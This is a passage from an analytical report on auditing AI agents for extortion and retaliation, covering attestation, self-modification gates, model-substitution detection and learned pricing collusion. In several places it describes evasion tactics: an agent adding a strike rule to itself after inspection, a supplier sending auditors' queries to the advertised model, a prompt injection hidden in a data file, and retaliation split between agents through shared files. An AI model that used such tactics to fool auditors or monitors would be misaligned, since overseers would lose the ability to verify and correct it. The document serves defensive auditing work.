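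*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that the outcome depends on how an agent makes decisions. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An agent following either theory might wish it could commit to a costly threat, but would drop it when the time came to carry it out. Such an agent has a reason to put the threat into code it can't change later, where an auditor can look for it.

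Updateless decision theory recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a puzzle. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying loses you $10, so the other two theories recommend refusing. An updateless agent pays, because before the flip a policy of paying has an expected value of $45.

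The same reasoning can support extortion. Suppose a fraction c of targets would give in to an agent known to strike after refusals. A policy of striking then earns 3c − (1 − c) on average, which is positive if c is above 1/4. An updateless author who expected c to be that high would strike after a refusal even if no program contained the threat. Targets would still need a reason to believe that the author makes decisions this way.

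Demski and colleagues also prove that one version of an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its payoff depends only on its behavior, not on the code that produces it. An audit can break this condition. For example, one policy might contain "strike if refused" while another adds that line to itself the day after inspection. Both may treat B identically, but the auditor would catch only the first. The agent then has a reason to prefer modifying itself, so the theorem doesn't assure an auditor that a policy will stay as inspected.

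An agent's goals may be more stable than its code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goals. Such an agent has no reason to abandon its goals, even if it is an extorter.

### Approving a successor in advance

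An enforcer might want to approve an agent once, together with every successor the agent will ever build. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied whether an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does. They called such agents "tiling" because the same design repeats from one generation to the next. The most direct approach runs into Löb's theorem, which is also the reason two copies of DupocBot cooperate:

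1. The parent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same proof system.
2. The parent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee: if the successor proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Both agents use the same proof system, so the parent has to prove that its own system's proofs of safety are always correct.
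4. By Löb's theorem, a parent that could prove this could also prove that any action is safe, including a harmful one.

A parent with a reliable proof system therefore can't give this guarantee. It could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation's proof system would be weaker than the last.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that general permission is harder to justify than permission for a single action, because the parent has to vouch for every judgement the successor might make. It discusses restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite as one remedy. It also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next without the agents' proof systems falling below a set strength. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective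 Agents* (2024) proposed logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem.

Demski and colleagues use probabilities instead of proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But their most realistic result, which they only sketch, assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. It also assumes the agent can tell how good a future choice will be before knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

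An enforcer can avoid much of this difficulty by approving successors one at a time. If each successor comes with a proof that its own code contains no forbidden clause, nobody has to vouch for all future successors. The difficulty returns if a successor acts on proofs it will find later, because the enforcer would then have to trust those proofs in advance.

### Proving which program is running

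Checking each version helps only if the version that runs is the one the auditor checked. Attestation can provide evidence of this. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used it to show people that an online agent's replies had passed through a published safety filter:

1. The developer loads a published program containing the filter into a secure enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program.
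2. The developer loads the private agent. The published program runs the agent and applies the filter to it.
3. When the agent replies to a user, the program requests a statement from the hardware. The statement contains the program's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the user's request and the reply.
4. The hardware signs the statement with a protected key, so the developer can't forge it.
5. The user checks the signature, then checks that the fingerprints match the published program, the request and the reply.

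The check caught every change in 10 trials that altered the filter's code, 100 that altered the signed statement and 100 that altered the reply. Using the enclave made the agent and its filters 25% to 38% slower.

An enforcer could publish a filter that blocks strikes after refusals and require agents to run behind it. The agents could then change freely as long as the filter stayed the same. B does better by refusing once the filter stops more than 40% of strikes. One filter in the study caught 54% of unsafe text. If the enforcer's filter blocked the same share of strikes, B would lose an average of 2.3 by refusing, less than the 3 that A demands. But A could restore the threat by raising the harm from 5 to above 6.5, or by searching the published filter for kinds of strike that it misses.

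Attestation proves that a particular program produced a particular reply. In Jin and colleagues' system, the fingerprint doesn't cover the private agent. That agent also relies on a language model run by an outside company, and users have to decide whether to trust that company. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety.

The timing of a check also matters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attestation as evidence that a system started with the approved software. The simulated system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with the approved versions only once, when a request arrives, so it would miss any later change.

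Agents that read each other's code also need attestation, because each has to know that the code it reads is the code its opponent runs. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, describes CrossGuard, a system that lets enclaves from different chipmakers verify one another.

### Detecting a substituted model

If a supplier doesn't offer attestation, an outside auditor can only study the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains how a dishonest supplier could defeat such a test by randomly mixing in answers from a cheaper model, or by recognising the auditor's questions and sending those to the advertised model.

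*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any of its normal settings. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services.

An extorter could use a substitute much less often, perhaps only after refusals. If 1% of encounters end in refusal, an auditor who samples 200 ordinary answers would see about two from the substitute. The auditor should therefore concentrate on encounters where a test agent refuses.

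### Later instructions and other agents

An agent can also turn harmful while its program stays the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on shared scientific computers. An attacker hides an instruction in a data file. An agent with valid credentials reads the file and follows the instruction, and it still passes identity checks.

Li and colleagues' system, AEGIS, checks the agent's actions instead. It uses the agent's task to set limits on which files, tools and network addresses the agent may use, then watches for violations and can suspend the agent. It detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers implemented, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the ordinary tasks they tested. In one comparison, the limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and adding a list of known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

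A monitor like this is less useful against extortion, because it would have nothing to detect until B refused. AEGIS also gathers evidence about once a second, so a faster strike could be over before the system responded.

Delegation can hide retaliation by dividing it between agents. If agent B refuses agent A's demand, A might write "B refused" in a shared file, and agent C might attack any agent named there. A never harms anyone directly, and C never learns what A demanded. Li and colleagues describe a similar way to steal data, in which one agent leaves the data in a shared folder and another sends it out. AEGIS looks for such cooperation by matching what one agent writes with what another soon reads. To test for retaliation, an auditor could run A and C together, once with B complying and once with B refusing.

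*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) proposes checking the supplier and model behind every request that a coordinating agent delegates, and rejecting requests that don't match an approved list. This would keep A from delegating the strike to an unapproved model, but an approved model could still act on A's message. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a platform that runs several agents in one protected environment and combines their fingerprints into a single identity. An auditor could then certify the group as one policy, and a change to any member would require a new audit.

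### Limiting what may change

An enforcer could allow some changes without a new audit. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes this for robots that keep learning. A robot may freely acquire skills and memories within a fixed contract that lists its powers. Software between the robot's mind and its body checks the effect of every proposed action. The robot can gain new powers only if its operator signs a change to the contract. The robot's official fingerprint covers the contract but not the robot's constantly changing neural network.

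Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the software recognises effects correctly, which is still an unsolved problem for open-ended actions. For extortion, the contract would also have to specify when an action is allowed, because the same strike may be lawful against a thief but unlawful against an agent that refused to pay. If the operator is the extorter, the operator's signature would not protect against this, so the enforcer would have to approve changes too.

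The enforcer also needs to know what a fingerprint leaves out. In *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), an agent's fingerprint covers the names of its skills but not their versions. A robot can upgrade its "grasp" skill from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 and keep its fingerprint and certificate. This is convenient for routine upgrades, but an upgrade to a skill called "collect payment" could also add a retaliatory strike without changing either one.

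### Checking every change

A stricter enforcer would inspect each change before it takes effect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent must get human approval to edit a skill during a session, and that an approved edit creates a new skill that someone must verify before the next session. *Anumati* (2026), a consent system for agents, requires fresh consent after any change to an agent's model, tools or reasoning settings. It includes even trivial changes because nobody has settled which changes matter.

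Auditors also need to check changes to an agent's memory. He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, point out that two requests can propose identical new memories when only one has proper authorisation, so an auditor has to see the evidence behind a change as well as its result. Their checker classified all 576 test cases correctly, although they generated the cases themselves. A check that only measured how similar the old and new memories were accepted 60% of the invalid changes. The test doesn't cover changes to the model's weights.

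If agents change often, the enforcer will want to automate the inspection. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on any automatic gate that accepts or rejects updates. Their argument uses an update that consults the gate about itself and does the opposite of what the gate expects. Applied to retaliation, it would look like this:

```
Update:
    if the gate approves Update:
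        strike agents that refuse
    else:
        never strike
```

If the gate approves this update, it lets in an extorter, and if it rejects the update, it blocks a harmless program. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such an update harder to write, but an owner can learn how the gate behaves from its past decisions.

The trick fails if the gate checks only what an update does within a fixed number of steps. The gate takes longer than that to run, so the update can't finish running it before the limit. But the gate then can't detect anything the update does after the limit.

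Moser and colleagues show how errors beyond the time limit can accumulate. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the gate, so it scores 0. Each update makes it solve one more task quickly but fail another completely. After five updates, all of which passed the gate, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. They suggest occasionally retesting with a longer time limit.

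Retaliation could similarly build up over several updates if the gate compared each version only with the one before. If each update could add 0.5 to the harm that follows a refusal, ten updates could add 5, the full strike. The gate should instead compare each version with the baseline.

Updates that are harmless individually can also cause harm when combined. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists changes that conflict through shared memory or permissions as an open problem. For example, one update might make A keep a list of agents that refused, and a later one might make A strike every agent on a list meant for thieves. If both updates use the same list, A now punishes refusals. The auditor therefore has to test the whole agent, including its memory, after each change.

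### Auditing the procedure that makes the changes

An auditor who has checked one change to an agent can't tell from it what the next will be. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves this with two systems that have the same language model, starting agent and first approved update. No test of the first step can distinguish them, even though one can go on to improve and the other never does.

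An auditor could instead examine the procedure that writes the updates, using the paired histories described above. This is the only check of these that directly targets an author who retaliates by choosing between unconditional programs. It also takes less work per update when an agent changes often, provided the procedure itself stays fixed.

That condition may not hold. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a self-modifying agent may be able to change how it learns and which edits it accepts. Koch (2026), in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?*, distinguishes changes to an ordinary rule, to a rule that controls other rules, and to the standard by which a system judges its own revisions. For A, these might be the price it demands, the procedure that rewrites its program after a refusal, and the test a rewritten program must pass.

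An enforcer could let A change its prices freely but require a new audit whenever the rewriting procedure or its test changes. Attestation could then show that both were still the audited versions. The auditor would also need a log of everything the procedure reads, because a later instruction can change what the procedure does even if its code stays the same.

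## Finding retaliation in learned pricing policies

A learning algorithm also rewrites a policy after each encounter, but the result is a table of values or a set of neural network weights, which nobody can read as code. Any punishment is spread across thousands of numbers. Economists who study pricing software have built and tested audits to find out whether these algorithms learn to punish rivals for cutting prices, which a court would have to establish under Harrington's proposed ban. They usually test a frozen policy, one with further learning switched off so that it responds the same way every time.

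### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the simulated market that many later audits use. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period, both firms choose a price at the same time from a list of 15, running from about 1.43 to 1.97. If the prices are p1 and p2, Firm 1 sells this amount:

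```
e^((2 - p1)/0.25) / (e^((2 - p1)/0.25) + e^((2 - p2)/0.25) + 1)
```

The final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The cheaper firm sells more, but some customers still prefer the other product. Multiplying a firm's sales by its price minus 1 gives its profit. This table shows the profits at two important prices, with Firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2 charges 1.47 | Firm 2 charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
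| **Firm 1 charges 1.47** | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.37, 0.12 |
| **Firm 1 charges 1.93** | 0.12, 0.37 | 0.34, 0.34 |

The competitive price is 1.47, because when both firms charge it, neither can gain in that period by changing its price. The monopoly price, 1.93, gives the firms their highest combined profit. If the firms can choose only between these two prices, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The collusion index measures where an outcome falls between the two:

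```
index = (average profit - competitive profit)
        / (monopoly profit - competitive profit)
```

An index of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. Some researchers calculate the index from prices instead of profits, which gives lower numbers. If both firms charge 1.775, for example, the index is 0.67 by price and about 0.86 by profit.

### Learning to set prices

Each firm chooses its prices by Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. The firm remembers both prices from the previous period, and each pair of prices is a state, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The firm keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price it could charge. Each of the 3,375 entries is the firm's estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that state, with each period's profit counting 5% less than the one before.

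After each period, the firm updates the entry it just used:

```
new value = 0.85 × old value
            + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the next state)
```

If the old value is 6, the profit is 0.34 and the best value in the next state is 6.4, the new value is about 6.06. In each period, the firm either charges the price with the highest value in its current row or picks a price at random to learn what happens. It picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2% of the time after a million.

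Calvano and colleagues stopped each session when neither firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 sessions with these settings, the profit-based collusion index averaged 0.85. The firms had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate except through their prices.

The firms might have kept prices high because they had learned to punish undercutting, or because they had failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, then let both learned policies run. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced firm typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

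Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned a scheme of reward and punishment, and two further results supported this. First, firms with no memory, which can't respond to a price cut, learned to charge nearly competitive prices. Second, after a small forced cut, both firms cut their prices even further before raising them again. The researchers argued that a system that was only drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to move away from it first.

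### Testing 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this conclusion much more stringently in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of firms for two million periods each in the same market, then froze the policies. The original pattern reappeared after a forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both firms returned to their earlier prices, or earlier cycle of prices, in 1,006.

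Next, they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 pairs the rival responded by lowering its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered just as they had after a cut. Two other researchers, Epivent and Lambin, had found the same response earlier. If the drop in price is a punishment, the firms also punish price increases that help them.

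Prices recovered because of how the two frozen policies move between states. Each state leads to exactly one next state, and there are only 225 states, so play must eventually repeat, either at one pair of prices or in a cycle. The states that lead to the same repeating pattern form its basin. In 914 pairs of policies, a single basin contained all 225 states, so prices had to return to the same pattern after any disturbance.

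Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ran the test on pairs of tables filled with random values:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of repeating patterns | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods to return | 5.14 | 14.08 |

Prices still returned in 70% of trials with random, untrained tables, so a return is weak evidence of punishment. Training made the return faster and more reliable.

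The response to a price rise and the single basin are also consistent with punishment. A firm that punishes and then forgives may treat any unexpected price as a violation, and it also brings prices back from every state. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) examined every equilibrium of a smaller version of the market. In all 25 of the fully collusive equilibria, a single basin covered every state.

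Other tests provide stronger evidence against a learned punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each firm with a scripted rival that charged a high price until undercut, then the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 firms, 1,577 undercut this rival within four periods and lost its cooperation. The researchers could write working punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, so the table format does not explain the missing scheme.

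They then matched firms from different training runs. The collusion index, measured by price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which is equivalent to both firms cutting their price from about 1.78 to 1.53. The index was about as low, at 0.138, when the matched firms came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement about what to charge does not by itself explain the fall.

Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop in collusion, from 0.85 to about 0.2 as measured by profit, when they rematched firms that could still learn. Those firms then regained much of their collusion in less than a tenth of the original training time. Almost none of the frozen policies' collusion carried over to a new partner.

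Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute this to how the firms explore. As random choices become rarer, each pair visits fewer states, and the table entries for other states stay close to their starting values or reflect only a few trials. A firm that meets a new partner can then end up in those rarely visited states. Finer price lists should make the problem worse. With training time held fixed, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues still measured 0.7 with 100 prices, but they used profits and trained until behavior was stable, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

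### Why a price war may not deter

A rival can cut its price after every undercut and still leave undercutting profitable. Suppose two firms each earn 4 per period at high prices. If one undercuts, it earns 7, and the rival responds with one period of low prices before returning to high prices. During that period, the undercutter earns 2 if it also charges a low price and 0 if it charges a high one.

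A firm that undercuts once and goes straight back to its high price earns 7 and then 0. It would have earned 8 over those two periods by cooperating, so undercutting once is unprofitable. But a firm that keeps its price low during the price war, then undercuts again as soon as the rival returns to the high price, earns 7, 2, 7, 2 and so on. That averages 4.5 per period, compared with 4 from cooperating.

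The forced price cut tests only the first plan, because the firm goes back to its learned policy after one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that this single cut was unprofitable in 946 of their 1,024 pairs. They then calculated the firm's best possible plan in each pair, holding the rival's policy fixed. The problem then has 225 states and no uncertainty, so a computer can find the most profitable price in each state, including its effect on later profits.

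The best plan raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already doing as well as they could, and both firms were doing so in only one pair. Prices stayed high because the firms never tried the more profitable plans. The forced cut was supposed to rule out this failure to learn.

This conflicts with the 2020 results of Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium, that firms gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average, and that even a clever opponent could gain little by exploiting them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation checked for a better single step only in states that normal play reaches. In the example above, the mistake is to charge a high price during the price war. A check limited to normal play would miss it, because no price war happens unless someone undercuts.

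The exact size of the gain is less certain. The best plan gained 10.4% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained pairs under the original stopping rule, but they trained only five pairs. The learning method also matters. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested algorithms that relearn from a store of past experiences. For most of their training, even a one-period price cut raised profit in more than half of the tests, but usually by no more than 1%.

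An auditor looking for threats can use the same calculation to run the deletion test on a frozen policy. If removing the harmful responses doesn't change the target's best plan, those responses aren't forcing the target to do anything. But a badly calibrated policy might still harm agents that refuse, so an enforcer should record the harm and its trigger even when the threat is ineffective.

### Mapping a policy's responses

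Forcing a price cut tests one path through a policy. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose mapping every path in a strategy graph, which has a dot for each state and an arrow from each state to the next. To draw it, an auditor needs to know what each frozen policy would charge in every state, but doesn't need the source code, the training data or any information about customers.

They began with a market small enough to solve completely, with two firms and three prices: low (competitive), middle and high (monopoly). The market has nine states and 101 equilibria. In one competitive equilibrium, both firms charge the low price in the next period, whatever the current state. In a fully collusive one, both firms keep charging the high price, but after a deviation they both charge the low price for one period before returning to the high price. This low-price state is a bottleneck, since every path back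 to the high price goes through it.

Three measurements capture the difference:

| | Competitive graph | Collusive graph |
|---|---|---|
| States whose return path goes through the busiest point outside the final outcome | 1 | 8 |
| States that lead directly to the final outcome, including itself | 9 | 2 |
| Average steps to the final outcome | 0.89 | 1.67 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then applied the measurements to 1,800 pairs of policies trained by Q-learning with 15 prices. They varied how much the firms valued future profit, which produced both competitive and collusive pairs. The correlation with the collusion index was 0.67 for the bottleneck measure, −0.67 for the number of direct routes and 0.57 for the average path length. Among the most collusive pairs, one state often lay on the return path of nearly every other. The first two measures also worked for a different learning algorithm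 and for a mix of pairs that had been trained together and pairs that had not.

A correlation of 0.67 means that the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index. This is strong enough to help decide which policies to examine more closely, but too weak to justify a fine. The graph also doesn't show whether prices are high, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that a bottleneck may come from an ordinary operating constraint or an arbitrary response in a state the firm rarely saw. They offer no cutoff for calling a policy collusive. A bottleneck also doesn't show that punishment deters undercutting. In the example with profits of 7 and 2, the rival always sends play through a price war, yet undercutting it is profitable.

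The method can also seriously understate collusion. Of the 101 equilibria, 28 look competitive when measured on their largest basin, but 27 of these contain a collusive price protected by permanent punishment. Both firms keep charging that price unless one deviates, and after any deviation they charge the low price forever. The collusive state is therefore cut off from the rest of the graph, and the largest basin looks just like competition.

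Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that Q-learning almost never produces permanent punishment, because firms that experiment would keep triggering it. But an agent that threatens others could easily have a rule for permanent punishment, especially if a person wrote part of its policy. An auditor can detect such a rule by forcing a deviation from the state the agents are actually in and checking whether play ever returns to that state.

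### Auditing from sales records

Hartline and colleagues doubt that regulators should rely on either reading code or running tests. They cite the cost and the risk to trade secrets. They also point out that regulators can learn little about how a neural network behaves from its code, and that a firm could hide its collusion from tests, as Volkswagen hid its emissions.

Their audit instead uses the prices and sales that an algorithm records while it operates. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by charging different prices, with its rivals' prices held fixed. In the simplest version, the auditor compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout.

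A seller can pass that simple test while colluding. In one example, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, but they collude at 0.66. The first seller can recognise customers who won't pay more than 0.50, and it charges them 0.30. No single price would earn it more than this mixture, but it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. The auditor therefore checks, for each price the seller charged, whether another would have earned more on those occasions. This stricter measure is called calibrated regret or swap regret.

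*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that if every seller's swap regret shrinks towards zero, the sellers end up in a kind of equilibrium of the one-round game. Each seller's price is then its best choice for that round alone, so fear of later punishment can't be what keeps prices high.

The auditor doesn't need to know a seller's costs, because the test uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret smallest. This means a seller can still pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. Sellers also have to try other prices occasionally so that the records show what those prices would have earned.

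This audit would flag the wrong agent in a case of extortion. Suppose A demands 3 from B in 100 encounters, B always pays, and A never has to retaliate. If A's recorded actions are held fixed, B would have saved 300 by refusing every time, so B has a large regret and A has none. B paid because of how A would have responded to a refusal, but the records don't show that response.

### High prices without threats

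Even if an auditor could find and remove every threat, prices might stay high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs. The seller with the lower price gets the sale, and the highest possible price is 1. The first seller uses a learning algorithm that guarantees vanishing regret. The second draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution and never reacts to its rival, so it can't make threats.

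This can raise prices. Suppose the second seller charges 1 about 37% of the time and otherwise spreads its prices between 0.37 and 1. It can choose the probabilities so that the first seller earns about 0.37 per round at any price in that range, and very slightly more at prices just below 1. The first seller learns to charge almost 1 and makes a sale whenever the second seller charges 1. The second seller makes all the other sales and also earns about 0.37 per round. Customers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price close to 0.

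Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that near-monopoly prices of this kind can be an equilibrium if the first seller's algorithm has vanishing swap regret. In such an equilibrium, neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm, including one that encodes threats.

The second seller would fail the swap-regret test, because it would have earned more by charging slightly less whenever it charged 1. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that regulators could solve the problem by banning all pricing algorithms that fail the test. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, pointed out that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," so a seller can have regret without doing anything the law has traditionally forbidden.

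Agents can also coordinate in a way that no single agent's record reveals. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If each of two bidders draws a bid uniformly from 0 to 1, the winning bid averages 2/3 when they draw independently but only 1/2 when they always bid the same number. Each bidder's bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that uses only one bidder's history flags colluders no more often than honest bidders. Xu and colleagues argue that regret tests can miss this collusion too.

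Comparing the two bidders would expose the pattern in a simulation. But real bidders respond to the same news, so honest ones often bid alike. In 24 days of Ethereum auction data, an auditor would have needed a correlation threshold of at least 0.5 to wrongly flag only 5% of honest pairs.

These two results are less of a problem for an enforcer that forbids only extortion, since nobody in either case suffers for refusing a demand. But they mean that even if a clean audit establishes that agents don't punish refusals, the prices they reach may still be unfair.

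### Training punishment away

A developer could try to keep an algorithm from learning to punish in the first place. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB that changes the reward during training:

```
training reward = profit - λ × D
```

D measures how differently the firm behaves after its rival defects, compared with after its rival cooperates. If a firm charges a high price 90% of the time after cooperation but only 20% after defection, D is 0.7. A firm that ignores defections has a D of 0 and receives no penalty. The developer chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty.

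This penalty removes the reason to punish, but two firms could still both learn to charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does. CURB therefore also adds invented experiences to the training, in which a firm undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond, to teach the firm that cutting prices is profitable.

In the two-firm market, CURB lowered the collusion index from 0.88 to almost 0 with λ at 0.2. It also worked with three firms, though it needed a larger penalty, and it substantially reduced collusion among firms that used small neural networks. Both parts of the method were necessary, since the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly and the invented experiences alone barely changed it.

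Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with two firms and a large enough λ, training can't settle on an equilibrium that relies on punishment. In this market, their formula requires λ to be at least about 1, but the experiments used at most 0.5, so the good results are experimental and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Sivachandran and Paleja also assume, based on the 2020 study, that Q-learning collusion works through punishment, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute.

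If a developer applied the penalty to every response to a refusal, the agent would also learn not to defend itself, which is the same problem that a strict ban on dependence has. But CURB requires the developer to define which actions count as defection. In these experiments, a price counted as defection if it was below the recent median. For extortion, the developer could count only refusals to give up something that the enforcer's list entitles an agent to keep. The training program would then need to recognise those refusals, which is much harder than comparing a price with a median.

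### From price cuts to refused demands

Most of the tests on frozen policies have a direct equivalent for threats:

| Pricing test | Equivalent for agent A's threats | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Force a price cut | Make a test agent refuse A's demand | Whether harm follows |
| Force a price rise | Have the test agent do something unusual but harmless, such as paying early | Whether A responds to refusals or to anything unfamiliar |
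| Match strangers | Use a target that A never met in training | Whether A's threats work on new targets |
| Calculate the rival's best plan | Calculate the target's best plan | Whether paying is the target's best choice |
| Test random tables | Test untrained versions of A | How often the pattern appears by chance |

The early-payment test matters because the pricing firms reacted to favours and price cuts alike. If A also strikes agents that pay early, a strike after a refusal doesn't show that A is enforcing its demand.

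Pricing and extortion may differ more in how learned policies perform against strangers. Two firms can collude through habits they share only with each other, but an extorter usually needs to threaten agents it hasn't met. A policy trained against a single partner might therefore make a poor extorter, but one trained against thousands of targets could learn a threat that works on most of them, and nothing in the pricing results suggests that the threat would fail on a new target.

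The pricing audits also depend on a tiny market. An auditor can list 225 states instantly, but three firms that choose among 100 prices and remember two periods have 100⁶, or a trillion, states. An agent that reads messages has too many possible states to list. The auditor would have to sample situations instead, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn caution that a sample may miss the rare responses that reveal a punishment.

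Researchers who simulate a market also know every profit exactly, because they wrote the formula. An auditor assessing a threat has to estimate how much the target would lose from a strike, and a mistake can reverse the conclusion. In the demand game, an auditor who estimated B's loss at 2.5 instead of 5 would wrongly conclude that B had no reason to pay 3.

Freezing a policy also departs from real use, where many agents keep learning. In the 2020 study, the rematched firms' policies worked badly with strangers at first, but the firms soon began to collude again. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) therefore treats a firm's strategy as a combination of its starting policy and the way it adapts during play. An auditor could test both by running the forced refusal twice, once with learning off and once with it on.

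Finally, the firms in these markets meet the same rival for hundreds of thousands of periods, so each has time to learn how the other reacts. In contrast, A may threaten B only once. B then can't learn by experimenting how A responds to a refusal. The auditor also has no long history between the two agents to study, so it would have to make many different test agents refuse A once each.

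## Finding retaliation in neural networks and language-model agents

Unlike the pricing policies, a language-model agent can take any text as input, and its responses depend on billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Why weights are not a readable policy

An auditor who has a neural network's weights can calculate its response to any input, but won't find a line such as "if refused, strike" in them. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. A response to a refusal can depend on millions of weights, which also affect the network's other responses.

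*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why agents can't read each other's networks the way they read code. First, a network that took another network's weights as input would have to be large enough to process them all, and the other network would then have to grow to read it in return. Second, many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's responses. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings, so a program that compared weights as text could defect against a network that differs from its own only in the order of its units.

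The weights are also only part of a language-model agent's policy, because its actions depend on its prompt, its tools and often its notes from earlier work. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, shows how much the prompt can matter. Garra repeated an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two language-model agents set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but one ended by warning them not to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting a rival could increase sales. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, average prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

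The agents also carried written "plans and insights" from one period to the next. In the original experiment, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from earlier points, replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged significantly more, although its weights and prompt were unchanged.

A certificate that covered only an agent's weights would be nearly worthless, because the owner could later add "harm anyone who refuses" to the prompt. The auditor also needs the prompt, the tools and the agent's notes. The prompt and tools can stay fixed, but the notes change with every encounter, so the auditor has to test the agent with many different sets of notes.

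### Asking the model

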